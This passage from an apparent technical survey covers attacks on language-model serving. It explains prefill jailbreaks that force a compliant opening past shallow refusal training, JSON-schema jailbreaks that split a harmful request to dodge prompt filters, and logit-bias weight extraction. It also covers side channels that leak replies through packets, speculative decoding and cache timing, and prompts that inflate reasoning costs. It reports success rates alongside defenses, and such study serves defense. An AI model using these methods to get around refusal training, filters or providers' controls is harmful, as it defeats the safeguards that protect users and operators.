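If the caller fixes the first $k$ tokens as $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_k$, the server doesn't draw them, and the first $k$ factors disappear:

$$P(y_{k+1}, \dots, y_n \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_k) = \prod_{t=k+1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_k, y_{k+1}, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

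In the earlier two-token example, the compliant opening had a probability of 1.8%. Suppose the model gives a full answer 60% of the time after such an opening. A forbidden request then gets a full answer about 1.1% of the time. If the caller forces the opening, that rises to 60%. The model behaves the same way after the opening in both cases, but the caller has skipped the point at which the model usually refuses.

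### Shallow safety training

The model could still refuse later in the reply, but safety training often does little to teach this. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that such training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few output tokens. They call this shallow safety alignment. A standard measure of the change at one position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

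$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ after safety training and $q_i$ is its probability before. If training raises the probability of a refusal from 10% to 98%, with compliance as the only alternative, $D$ is about 2.2. If it moves the probabilities of two tokens from 45% and 55% to 50% each, $D$ is about 0.005. In safety-trained models, the divergence is large for the first few tokens and then drops sharply.

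Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, explain why safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. People usually put a refusal at the start of a reply, so the training examples do too. Training methods also penalize large departures from the original model, and changing the first few tokens can change everything after them with little penalty. When the researchers gave 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B, all its refusals began with the token "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill".

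They turned this into a defense in which the server forces each reply to start with a token that typically begins a refusal, such as "I". Since "I" can also start a harmless answer, this restricts ordinary replies very little. They tested the defense against eight kinds of jailbreak, but not against forced openings.

### Tests on open-weight models

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 23 kinds of opening on 50 models. They used 179 harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and wrote five versions of each kind of opening for every request. An attempt counted as successful only if two judge models both rated the reply as seriously harmful. They also sent each request 115 times without an opening, to separate the effect of the openings from that of repeated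 attempts.

When an attacker could try all 115 openings, success approached 100% for nearly every model. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant of six large recent models, with an attack success rate of 75%. The best single kind of opening worked on 74% of requests with GLM-4.7 and more than 90% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones.

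DeepSeek-R1 also answered 83% of the requests at least once without any opening, so the openings added at most 17 percentage points. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) uses this difference as its measure of the attack:

$$P(\text{comply} \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_k) - P(\text{comply} \mid x)$$

A generic opening such as "Sure, I can help you with that" worked on an average of only 20% of requests across the six models. Openings that named the topic of the request averaged 47%, and the most effective kinds averaged about 70%. This suggests that recent models often recover from a short compliant opening. Shallow alignment therefore probably describes them less well than it described Gemma and Llama-2, the models in the 2024 version of the paper by Qi and colleagues.

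Most of the reasoning models wrote the harmful material in their reasoning and often refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues count this as a successful attack. That makes sense for open-weight models, whose users can read the reasoning, but the reported success rates may be too high for a hosted service that hides it.

Openings placed in the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, succeeded in 25% of all attempts. When the caller skipped the reasoning stage and forced the start of the final answer, the success rate rose to at least 99%. Skipping the reasoning also lowered the model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points. An opening written specifically for this model worked on 92% of requests and lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points.

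These success rates depend on automated judges, and the researchers didn't check whether the harmful answers were factually correct.

### Forcing the reasoning as well

In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) tested whether invented reasoning, an invented opening or the combination causes the effect in hosted models. They sent 100 AdvBench requests to each of three models under six conditions. One set of tests used the same opening for every request, and another used openings that named the task. The table shows how often the models gave a harmful answer.

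| Model | Request alone | Reasoning only | Same opening: alone / with reasoning | Specific opening: alone / with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1% | 1% | 78% / 99% | 83% / 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0% | 0% | 19% / 65% | 56% / 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 1% / 1% | 1% / 0% |

Invented reasoning had no effect on its own, although imitating a model's reasoning in a user message had worked on several OpenAI models. Combining invented reasoning with a forced opening made the attack considerably more effective on Gemini and DeepSeek.

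Brůna and colleagues think this depends on where the invented text stops. The invented reasoning ended with a complete sentence, so the model could easily start a refusal next. The invented opening stopped mid-sentence, where the most likely next words complete the promised answer. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure the next-word probabilities at those two points.

Claude Haiku 4.5 can resist forced openings even though its interface accepts them. In the worst condition, in 8% of cases it started a harmful answer and then stopped. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged all the replies, including its own. A researcher who rescored one of the 18 sets of replies agreed with its judgments 92% of the time.

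### Teaching a model to refuse later

Developers can include forced openings in safety training. *INSEP* (2026) describes a method that pairs each harmful request with one of 86 compliant openings, chosen at random at every training step, and trains the model to refuse anyway. The tests use different openings, so a model can't pass by memorizing the 86.

Other methods extend the effect of safety training further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with its staged training, compared with 3.3 with standard DPO. The models trained in stages also resisted forced openings better.

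*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a defense designed for ordinary jailbreaks cut the average success rate of forced openings from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models. But attacks on one of them, Llama3-8B, still succeeded at least 83.5% of the time.

A server can also intervene while the model is writing. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) found that the model's internal refusal signal fades during a forced opening until it is no stronger than for a harmless request. A separate signal that the request is harmful also weakens but remains detectable. Its defense measures both signals before the opening and restores the refusal signal as the model continues. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also uses the model's internal vectors to detect harmful replies. It reports nearly 100% refusal regardless of the harmful opening's length, and almost no refusals of harmless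 requests.

*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a decoding method in which the server starts with a complete draft and repeatedly adjusts the logits of all its tokens together, guided by a model that scores replies. The end of the reply can then influence its beginning, which ordinary decoding doesn't allow. The adjustments take more computation than writing the reply once. The main tests used Llama models with only 1 to 8 billion weights.

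A simpler option is to run a classifier on the model's vectors for the request, as *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) recommends. Each position's vectors depend only on that position and earlier ones, and the opening comes after the request, so it can't change the vectors the classifier uses. The classifier works only if the harmful request is in the prompt.

### How a schema masks tokens

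Most output grammars take the form of a JSON schema, which lists the fields of a reply and the values each may have. JSON is a common text format for exchanging data between programs. Suppose the assistant's developer wants to know whether the stranger is asking for a change and which day he prefers. Her schema has a field called "change", which can be "yes" or "no", and a field called "day", which can be "Thursday" or "Friday". The server converts the schema into rules and checks after each token what may come next. Treating each value as one token, the steps look like this:

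| Reply so far | What the grammar allows next |
| --- | --- |
| nothing | `{"change":` |
| `{"change":` | `"yes"` or `"no"` |
| `{"change": "yes"` | `, "day":` |
| `{"change": "yes", "day":` | `"Thursday"` or `"Friday"` |
| `{"change": "yes", "day": "Friday"` | `}` |

At each step, the server masks the tokens that don't fit:

$$z_i' = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if the grammar allows token } i \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

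Softmax then gives the masked tokens a probability of zero. Suppose the logits for the day are 4 for Monday, 3 for Friday and 2 for Thursday. Without the schema, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The schema masks Monday, which raises Friday to about 73% and Thursday to about 27%.

The mask guarantees the form of the reply but not its accuracy. If the stranger asked for Monday, the assistant would still report Thursday or Friday. The developer could avoid this by allowing "other" as a value.

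### Instructions inside a schema

If the grammar allows only one token at some point, that token gets a probability of 100%, however low its original probability. A caller can therefore force exact text anywhere in the reply by including a schema field with only one permitted value, and that text becomes part of the context for all later fields. A field's name can also act as an instruction, because a model will write something different in a field called "complaint" than in one called "polite reply".

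A filter that reads only the prompt misses this. The prompt might say "Process this data" while the actual request is in the schema.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, tested attacks of this kind on 13 models. They class the schema as part of the control plane (the settings that govern generation) rather than the data plane (prompts and replies). The simpler attack, which put the whole harmful request in the schema, succeeded on 96% to 100% of AdvBench requests with nine models, and filtering the prompt made no difference. When the researchers used Llama-Guard-3 to check the schema too, the attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 100% to 3.4%.

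A second attack split the request between the prompt and the schema so that neither part looked harmful by itself. With the same schema filter, it worked on 98.1% of AdvBench requests against GPT-4o, and on 89% to 98% of requests in five test sets against four stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When another copy of GPT-4o checked the prompt and schema together, the attack still succeeded 75.8% of the time.

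Zhang and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their claim that safety training alone can't stop these attacks. The grammar controls the fixed fields, but the model still chooses what to write in the free ones and could refuse there. Claude Haiku 4.5 did something similar after forced openings. Zhang and colleagues left out Anthropic's models because they believed Anthropic's interface didn't accept schemas. Anthropic added schema support in November 2025, so researchers could now test its models.

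A service should check the prompt and schema together, since a harmful request can be split between them. It should also check the finished reply, because a split request still has to produce recognizable harmful text there. Developers should avoid building schemas from outside text. If an email assistant's code used subject lines as permitted values, a stranger could write part of the schema by sending an email.

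### How much a token bias changes

A token bias adds a number $b_i$ to the logit of token $i$. At a temperature of 1, the odds of that token, meaning its probability divided by the probability of all the others, become

$$\frac{p_i'}{1 - p_i'} = \frac{e^{z_i + b_i}}{\sum_{j \neq i} e^{z_j}} = e^{b_i} \cdot \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}$$

A bias of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a bias of −1 divides them by the same factor. In the two-token example, the odds of compliance are about 1 to 55. Since $e^4$ is about 55, a bias of 4 makes the two tokens equally likely. A bias of 8 gives the compliant opening a probability of 98.2%.

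A real model can refuse in many ways, so lowering the logit of one word may only lead it to refuse in different words. But the refusals Gu and colleagues collected were so uniform that a few logit biases might have affected most of them. The tests with respelled requests showed that changing the first word doesn't guarantee a harmful answer.

Biases are also harder to control than forced openings because they normally apply at every step. A bias strong enough to force a word at the start can make the model repeat it throughout the reply. Brůna and colleagues nevertheless list biases as another way to impose an opening, so a provider that withdraws forced openings should limit biases too. (Callers can also use biases to extract a model's probabilities.)

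### What providers have withdrawn

Several providers no longer let callers write the start of a reply. The table combines Brůna and colleagues' check of provider interfaces with newer information from Anthropic.

| Interface or model | Forced opening |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's two main text interfaces | ignored |
| Gemini 3, Google's own interface | not accepted |
| Gemini 3, OpenAI-compatible interface | accepted |
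| DeepSeek V4 | accepted, along with invented reasoning |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | accepted |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Fable 5 and Haiku 5.5 | not accepted |

The two Gemini rows show that a feature withdrawn from one interface can remain available through another. Brůna and colleagues carried out their attack through Google's second interface, which lets developers use Gemini with software written for OpenAI's models. They reported their findings to the affected providers in May 2026.

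Anthropic has also withdrawn forced tool use from several models. This feature lets the caller require the model to call a tool, either any tool or a particular one, instead of answering in words. A developer could use it to make sure the assistant always creates a calendar entry. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 returned an error for such requests. One plausible reason is that a forced call, like a forced opening, gives the model less opportunity to reason first or refuse.

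Anthropic recommends strict tool use or structured outputs instead. With strict tool use, the model decides whether to call a tool, but any call must match the tool's schema. Developers still get the reliable format they usually wanted from a forced call. But both options rely more on the schema, so a filter that reads only the prompt becomes a weaker safeguard.

### Why open-weight users keep all three

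A provider can't withdraw these features from someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine. That user can force an opening by placing text after the marker that starts the assistant's message. They also have access to the logits in the computer's memory, so they can mask them or add a bias before drawing a token. If a program such as llama.cpp removed these options, users could restore them because its source code is public. They can also switch off any filter or decoding defense.

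The same users can remove refusals by editing the weights. Struppek and colleagues compared the two methods and found roughly similar success. The modified models answered 78% to 98% of the harmful requests. Another model rated the replies with forced openings better in 87% of comparisons for GPT-OSS-120B, but rated the modified models' replies better in 86% and 92% of comparisons for two Qwen3-Next models. Forced openings are easier to use because they don't require changing files.

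If the stranger can only send email, he has none of this control, even when the email assistant runs on the manager's laptop. But if her model server accepts connections from the internet, anyone who finds it can act as an API caller and use whichever of the three features it offers.

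## What outputs, timing and traffic reveal

An attacker can also leave the reply unchanged and learn from its content or from the way it arrives. An API caller can work out some of the model's weights, and a network observer can sometimes tell what a reply is about. Someone on the host can reconstruct much of the text itself. (A co-tenant can use cached prefixes and shared quantization scales, as described earlier.)

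### The last layer in the model's scores

The model gets its logits by multiplying its final vector, $h$, by a matrix $W$ with one row per vocabulary token:

$$z = Wh$$

The list of logits, $z$, is much longer than $h$. In the smallest LLaMA model, $h$ has 4,096 numbers and $z$ has 32,000, so most logits follow from the others. A tiny model with four tokens and a hidden size of 2 could have

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

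Three prompts might then give these results:

| Hidden vector | Logits |
| --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| (2, 2) | 2, 2, 4, 2 |

The caller sees only the logits, but can work out that the third list is 0.8 times the first plus 0.4 times the second. Every later list is also a combination of the first two, so the hidden size must be 2. With a hidden size of 4,096, normally none of the first 4,096 lists is a combination of earlier ones, but the next list is.

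Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) turned this into an attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Because of rounding, real lists of logits are never exact combinations of each other, so they looked for the number of dimensions beyond which the remaining variation is only as large as rounding error. They found the hidden size to within one for five of six open models. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

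The same lists also reveal $W$ up to an unknown invertible matrix $G$. Since $Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h)$, a model with $WG$ as its last layer could produce the same logits.

OpenAI's interface didn't return full lists of logits at the time. It returned the logarithms of the five highest probabilities and let callers add a bias to chosen tokens. If $R$ is the most likely token, a large bias $B$ lifts another token $i$ into the top five beside it. With $y$ for the returned log-probabilities, the caller can calculate

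$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Each request gives this difference for four tokens, and repeating it with other tokens fills in the rest of the list.

Carlini and colleagues tested OpenAI models available in January 2024, with the company's permission. Extracting the last layer cost $4 for ada, with a hidden size of 1,024, and $12 for babbage, with 2,048. They also found the hidden sizes of babbage-002 (1,536) and two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed the sizes were correct but asked them not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Finding those two sizes cost $200 and $800, and they estimated that extracting the full last layer would cost ten times as much.

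The attack reveals the weights of one layer and the model's width, which tends to increase with its total size, but it doesn't reveal any customer's text. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the nonlinear layers before that one, and no immediate practical consequences of knowing the layer it recovers.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggests several such changes, including replacing biases with a list of forbidden tokens and refusing requests that use biases and probabilities together. Refusing those requests would make the attack about ten times as expensive.

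Callers who can set biases can recover logits even if the interface hides probabilities. A caller can raise one token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias required reveals the difference between its logit and the original top token's. The best version of this method needed 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 when the interface returned probabilities.

### Which models still return probabilities

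As with temperature, OpenAI accepts requests for probabilities only when reasoning is off, so GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can return them, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't. The feature hasn't always worked as documented. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users who tested GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 got the chosen token's probability, but requests for alternatives often returned a server error.

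Google offered probabilities for Gemini, then withdrew them from newer models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced them on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, to let developers see alternatives to the model's output. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, later asked on Google's forum why the newer models didn't return them. A reply that appears to come from Google staff said the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. J_Kvt still got probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported losing them on 2.5 as well.

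Pydantic, which makes a library for building AI applications, documents a setting for xAI's models that requests up to 20 alternatives per token. The documentation doesn't specify which Grok models support it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every logit, but they already have the weights.

### What rounding gives away

An attacker who can set logit biases but can't see probabilities can learn the differences between logits, but not their absolute level. For example, logits of 30 and 28 give the same probabilities as logits of 29 and 27. In exact arithmetic, adding the same biases to each pair would also lead to the same choice of token.

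Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found in October that real arithmetic gives the level away. Computers store large numbers more coarsely than small ones, and in the usual formats the gap between neighboring numbers doubles at every power of two. Suppose the gap is 0.1 between 16 and 32, and 0.2 between 32 and 64. A caller adds 2 to the first logit and 4.075 to the second:

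| Logits | Exact sums | Rounded sums | Token chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 and 28 | 32 and 32.075 | 32 and 32 | first, if it wins ties |
| 29 and 27 | 31 and 31.075 | 31 and 31.1 | second |

The chosen token now depends on the level. In the 32-bit format that Chen and Gong studied, adjacent numbers are about two millionths apart just below 32 and four millionths apart just above it, so the biases have to be very precise.

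A caller who roughly knows the range of the logits can recover two of them exactly with at most 52 requests. Otherwise, the search takes longer. Chen and Gong ran Qwen3-0.6B on their own vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp servers and recovered the logits for all 128 test prompts on each server, using an average of 118.5 requests per prompt.

One exact logit and the known differences give the whole list of logits. The exact logit also reveals a component shared by all rows of the last layer, which previously couldn't be recovered from token choices alone. Chen and Gong extracted the complete last layer, again up to $G$, from a toy model with 260,000 weights and a vocabulary of 512 tokens. This took 1.4 to 2.7 million token choices. Only about 1.8% of them were used to find the level, and the rest were used to measure differences one token at a time, so a vocabulary of 100,000 would need roughly 200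 times as many choices per prompt. A larger hidden size would also require more prompts.

Chen and Gong didn't test the attack on a commercial service, where several conditions make it harder. The logits have to stay identical from one request to the next. When they changed the batch size from 1 to 4, 15 of 16 recovered pairs changed, and a busy server changes its batch size constantly. The attack also relies on greedy decoding, which callers can't request from the newest Claude models or from GPT-6 Astra.

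A server can prevent the leak by subtracting the largest logit from every logit before adding any bias. Both pairs in the example then become 0 and −2, so the same biases produce the same choice. Many servers already do this subtraction as part of softmax, but it doesn't prevent the leak if the bias has already been added. In Chen and Gong's tests, subtracting first removed all 2,578 cases in which the choice had depended on the level. It changed none of 9,216 greedy choices under random biases. An operator who also uses repetition penalties should check the order of the steps, since those penalties can depend on the level.

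### Packet sizes and intervals

The office's internet provider can't read the manager's summary, but it can see the packets that carry it. Chat services usually stream a reply, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Encryption adds a nearly constant number of bytes, so a packet's size reveals the length of its token. "Move delivery to Friday" would appear as tokens of 4, 9, 3 and 7 characters, counting the spaces.

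Many phrases fit a given sequence of token lengths, but a language model can predict which are likely, and each further length narrows the choice. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) reports that Weiss and others reconstructed about 27% of model outputs from token lengths in 2024.

Intervals between packets also carry information, because some methods servers use to speed up decoding work better on some texts than on others. Carlini and Nasr used these intervals to attack GPT-4 and Claude in 2024. Wei and colleagues point out that network congestion and server load disturb timings but not packet sizes. In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) describe earlier work that used only the total response time to estimate the number of tokens in a translation, then inferred the target language from that number.

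### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding makes a reply two to five times faster. In its basic form, a small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps the correct ones. Among other versions, LADE drafts tokens from word sequences it has cached, REST from a collection of text it searches, and EAGLE from the large model's internal vectors.

Suppose the summary begins "The sender asks to move Thursday's delivery". The small model might predict "sender asks to move" correctly but get "Thursday's" wrong. The first words then arrive together in one large packet, and "Thursday's" arrives alone in a small one. Since some texts are easier to predict than others, the sequence of packet sizes depends on the content.

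Wei and colleagues tested this on a chatbot for medical questions. Their attacker knew the 50 questions a patient might ask, sent each one up to 30 times, recorded the packet sizes, and trained a classifier to recognize the patterns. The table shows how often the classifier identified a patient's question, compared with the 2% expected from random guessing.

| Method | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1 |
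| --- | --- | --- |
| REST | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD (small draft model) | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | 77.6% | 24.0% |

EAGLE had the lowest rates but the most realistic setup, a remote server running vLLM. The other three were research prototypes, with main models of 1 to 7 billion weights.

A real attacker rarely knows the exact questions. An attacker who trained on substitutes, such as questions about the 50 most common diseases, identified the disease or symptoms in 20% to 40% of cases, compared with 2% to 6% for guessing. That is still a serious leak for a medical service. The manager is at less risk because her summaries don't come from a short list that someone could record in advance.

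An attacker with only a user's access can also recover the text collection that REST draws its guesses from, at more than 25 tokens per second, by observing which guesses are right. An operator who puts confidential documents in this collection exposes them to every user.

### Padding and combining packets

A server can hide packet sizes by adding meaningless bytes, or hold tokens back and send those from several rounds together. Wei and colleagues measured how much each method reduced the classifier's accuracy:

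| Defense | Reduction in accuracy | Size of each packet's content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combining several rounds | up to 50% | no added bytes |
| Random padding | 70% | up to 8.7 times larger |
| Padding to a fixed size | 98% | 230 times larger |

Combining rounds makes the text appear in bursts. Padding packets to a fixed size sends much more data, but the total for one reply is still small. If padding increased each packet from 5 bytes to 1,150, a reply of 300 packets would take up about 345 kilobytes, roughly as much as a small photograph. A single user would hardly notice the extra data, but a provider with millions of users would.

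Padding every token to the same length works against the older attack but not this one. A packet with four padded tokens is still four times as large as a packet with one, and Wei and colleagues identified more than half of the prompts despite the padding.

A developer can also turn off streaming. The observer then sees only the total size and the total time, but the user has to wait for the complete reply, which matters little for a two-line summary.

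### Lookups in the processor cache

Someone running a program on the server can learn much more than someone watching the network. The server uses lookup tables to tokenize text, embed tokens and turn its output back into text. These tables store the entries for different tokens at different places in memory.

A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which is unrelated to the key-value cache. When the server looks up the entry for "Friday", the processor copies a 64-byte line containing it into this cache. An attacker's program may be able to detect the copying even if it can't read the line. If it shares the memory that holds the entry with the server, it can remove the line from the cache and read it again a moment later. A fast read means the server has used the line since it was removed. If the memory isn't shared, the attacker's program can fill part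 of the cache with its own data and check which pieces the server's lookups push out.

Adiletta and Sunar monitored the embedding table, where the model looks up each token of its reply before computing the next. These lookups reveal the reply. In a single run, they recovered 80% to 90% of an API key but at most 40% of ordinary English text. The model's other work keeps pushing embeddings out of the cache, so an attacker who monitors too many entries misses lookups. A key uses few different tokens, so an attacker can more easily monitor them all.

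The attacker must run a program on the same processor as the inference program, and the two programs must share the physical memory that holds the embeddings. This can happen when the operating system merges identical memory pages to save space. The researchers suspect the attack also depends on memory shared between the processor and the GPU.

*Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the detokenizer, which turns the chosen numbers back into text on the main processor even when the model runs on a GPU. The attacker's program doesn't need a shared table. It shares only the tokenizer library's code, as programs on the same computer normally do. The program uses this code to detect when a lookup is happening, then checks which parts of the cache have changed. Several tokens can leave the same trace, so a language model trained on these traces works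 out the most plausible text.

The researchers recovered the meaning of replies on a laptop and a desktop, and from OpenClaw, a popular agent that people run locally. The attacker's program needs no special privileges, so on the manager's laptop it could be an editor plugin. But it must run on the same processor core as the server, which is possible with simultaneous multithreading. This feature lets one core run two programs at once and is on by default in most consumer computers. Turning it off reduces performance by 25% to 35%.

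The attacker also has to learn which trace belongs to which token, which he does by sending his own prompts to the local server. Ollama accepts prompts from any program on the machine by default. Requiring a password would probably make this step harder.

### Confidential virtual machines

A customer who doesn't trust a cloud provider can rent a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory so even the owner of the hardware can't read it. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (*TDXRay*) still recovered prompts from machines protected by TDX, Intel's version of this technology.

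Their attacker controls the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. He could be a dishonest provider or an intruder who has taken over the host. The hypervisor can't read the customer's memory, but it can temporarily block access to parts of it. The attacker blocks every 4,096-byte page of memory that the tokenizer uses except one. When the tokenizer needs another page, the processor stops the virtual machine and reports which page it was. The attacker notes the page, unblocks it, and blocks the previous one. This gives him the order in which the tokenizer visits pages, and cache timing narrows each visit to a 64-byte line.

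Hornetz and colleagues reconstructed prompts from a single run, with an average similarity to the original of 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. If the email assistant ran on such a machine, an attacker could reconstruct its prompts, including the developer's instructions and the stranger's email. Protecting the GPU doesn't prevent the attack, because tokenization normally happens on the main processor.

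The researchers tested three Intel Xeon server processors under favorable conditions, with one virtual processor per machine and a fixed clock speed to reduce noise. Intel explicitly excludes this kind of leak from TDX's protections and leaves software developers to deal with it.

Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer that reads memory in the same pattern whatever the text is, and they consider the slowdown acceptable. This design protects only the tokenizer, and closing the underlying leaks would require changes to the hardware. Zhou and colleagues found that customers can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider without the provider's help. A developer who uses a hosted model would therefore depend on the provider to install the safer tokenizer. If she rents a virtual machine and runs an open-weight model on it, she can install the tokenizer herself.

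## When generation stops and what it costs

An attacker who can't read a reply or choose its content may still be able to make it longer, and every extra token takes time and costs someone money.

The loop that writes a reply can end in four ways. The model can produce the end token, which it learned in training to put after a finished answer. The server can find a stop string in the reply, which is text that the API caller listed in the request. The reply can reach a length limit. Or the application can halt the loop, for example because the manager closed the window or a timer ran out.

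The email assistant's developer could list a blank line as a stop string, so that the server stops before the model adds a comment below the summary. She could also limit replies to 200 tokens and have her code stop waiting after 30 seconds. The stranger can't change these settings but could trigger them, for instance by getting the model to write a blank line too early, which would cut the summary short.

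The attacker has more influence over the end token, because the model calculates its probability from the context, which includes his email. If that probability were the same at every step, say $h$, the average reply would be $1/h$ tokens long. A probability of 1% would give 100 tokens, and 0.01% would give 10,000. In practice the end token is very unlikely in the middle of a sentence and likely once the answer seems complete, so text that keeps the answer from seeming complete makes the reply longer.

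In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025), Manu, Guo and colleagues measured how well short pieces of text can delay the end of a model's reply. They trained a small network to write these texts, each up to 64 tokens long, then ran each model 1,000 times with a limit of 16,384 output tokens.

| Model | Average reply in tokens: without / with the added text | Replies that hit the limit: without / with |
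| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 2,687 / 11,061 | 2.3% / 46.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,477 / 8,342 | 0.2% / 28.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,671 / 3,113 | 1.8% / 0.3% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 369 / 2,055 | 0.0% / 0.0% |

These are small, old models. Llama-2-13B-chat never hit the limit, perhaps because chat training teaches a model when to stop, but Phi-3-mini also had chat training and did worst. The researchers didn't test whether a filter would detect the added text, which they say may look unnatural.

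### Why output costs more than input

The server processes the whole prompt in one pass, but every later token needs a pass of its own and attends to everything before it. In one attention head, the token at position $i$ requires $i$ comparisons between a query and a key. With $n$ input tokens and $m$ output tokens, that makes

$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2} + \sum_{k=1}^{m-1}(n+k)$$

comparisons, where the first term is prompt processing and the second is decoding. Here are two requests with the same total number of tokens:

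| | 100 tokens in, 10,000 out | 10,000 tokens in, 100 out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons in prompt processing | 5,050 | 50,005,000 |
| Comparisons in decoding | 50,994,900 | 994,950 |
| Passes through the model | 10,000 | 100 |

A long prompt with a short reply and a short prompt with a long reply both need about 51 million comparisons per head. The server can do nearly all of these comparisons at once for the long prompt, but the long reply takes 10,000 passes, one after another. If a decoding pass takes 20 milliseconds, decoding takes 200 seconds for the long reply and 2 seconds for the short one. Batching lets other requests share these passes, but the long reply takes up more and more cache memory until it ends.

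Amplification is the number of output tokens divided by the number of input tokens. A 100-token request that produces a 10,000-token reply has an amplification of 100. Manu and colleagues report a different ratio, output tokens divided by the size of the context window. A caller can also exhaust a server by supplying a template with nested loops, but amplification requires only text.

Reasoning models widen the gap because their reasoning counts as output:

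$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{reasoning tokens} + \text{answer tokens}}{\text{input tokens}}$$

If 9,900 of the 10,000 tokens are hidden reasoning, the manager sees a normal 100-token summary. She may notice the wait, but she can't tell from the text that the summary cost a hundred times as much as usual.

### Induced long reasoning

In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short puzzles that make other models reason for a long time. They tested the puzzles on ten models, seven of them open-weight. The table compares the average output tokens, including reasoning, for factual questions, problems from a mathematics competition, and the puzzles.

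| Model | Factual questions | Competition mathematics | Puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 21,538 |
| Kimi K2 | 48 | 3,325 | 2,688 |
| Average of all ten | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 |

The puzzles produced 16 times as much output as the factual questions but only 1.6 times as much as the mathematics problems. An attacker can therefore get most of the effect by copying competition mathematics problems from the internet, without training anything. On Kimi K2, which the researchers class as a model without explicit reasoning, the mathematics problems worked better than the puzzles.

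These puzzles averaged 181 input tokens, with an amplification ratio of about 104 output tokens per input token. A shorter set averaged 60 input tokens and had a higher ratio, 287 overall and as much as 640 on one model, but it produced less output, averaging 17,096 tokens. Total output therefore matters more to a provider than the ratio.

To test detection, Liu and colleagues sent a third set of puzzles to Qwen3-32B. They measured how improbable each prompt's wording was and used GPT-4o to judge whether the prompt was designed to cause excessive reasoning. Together, these two checks flagged 0.2% of the puzzles. Adding a check of the first 2,000 output tokens raised this to 1.6%, hardly more than the 1.1% of ordinary mathematics problems flagged by the same checks. This isn't surprising, since a hard puzzle is a legitimate request.

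The researchers also simulated a server that handles one request at a time. If a share $f$ of the requests are attacks and each takes $r$ times as long as a normal one, the attacks use

$$\frac{fr}{fr + 1 - f}$$

of the server's time. With $f = 10\%$ and $r = 16$ this is 64%, which matches the 64.3% in the simulation with a limit of 32,000 output tokens. The server processed about half as many honest requests as before. Real servers run many requests together, so the effect on other customers could be quite different.

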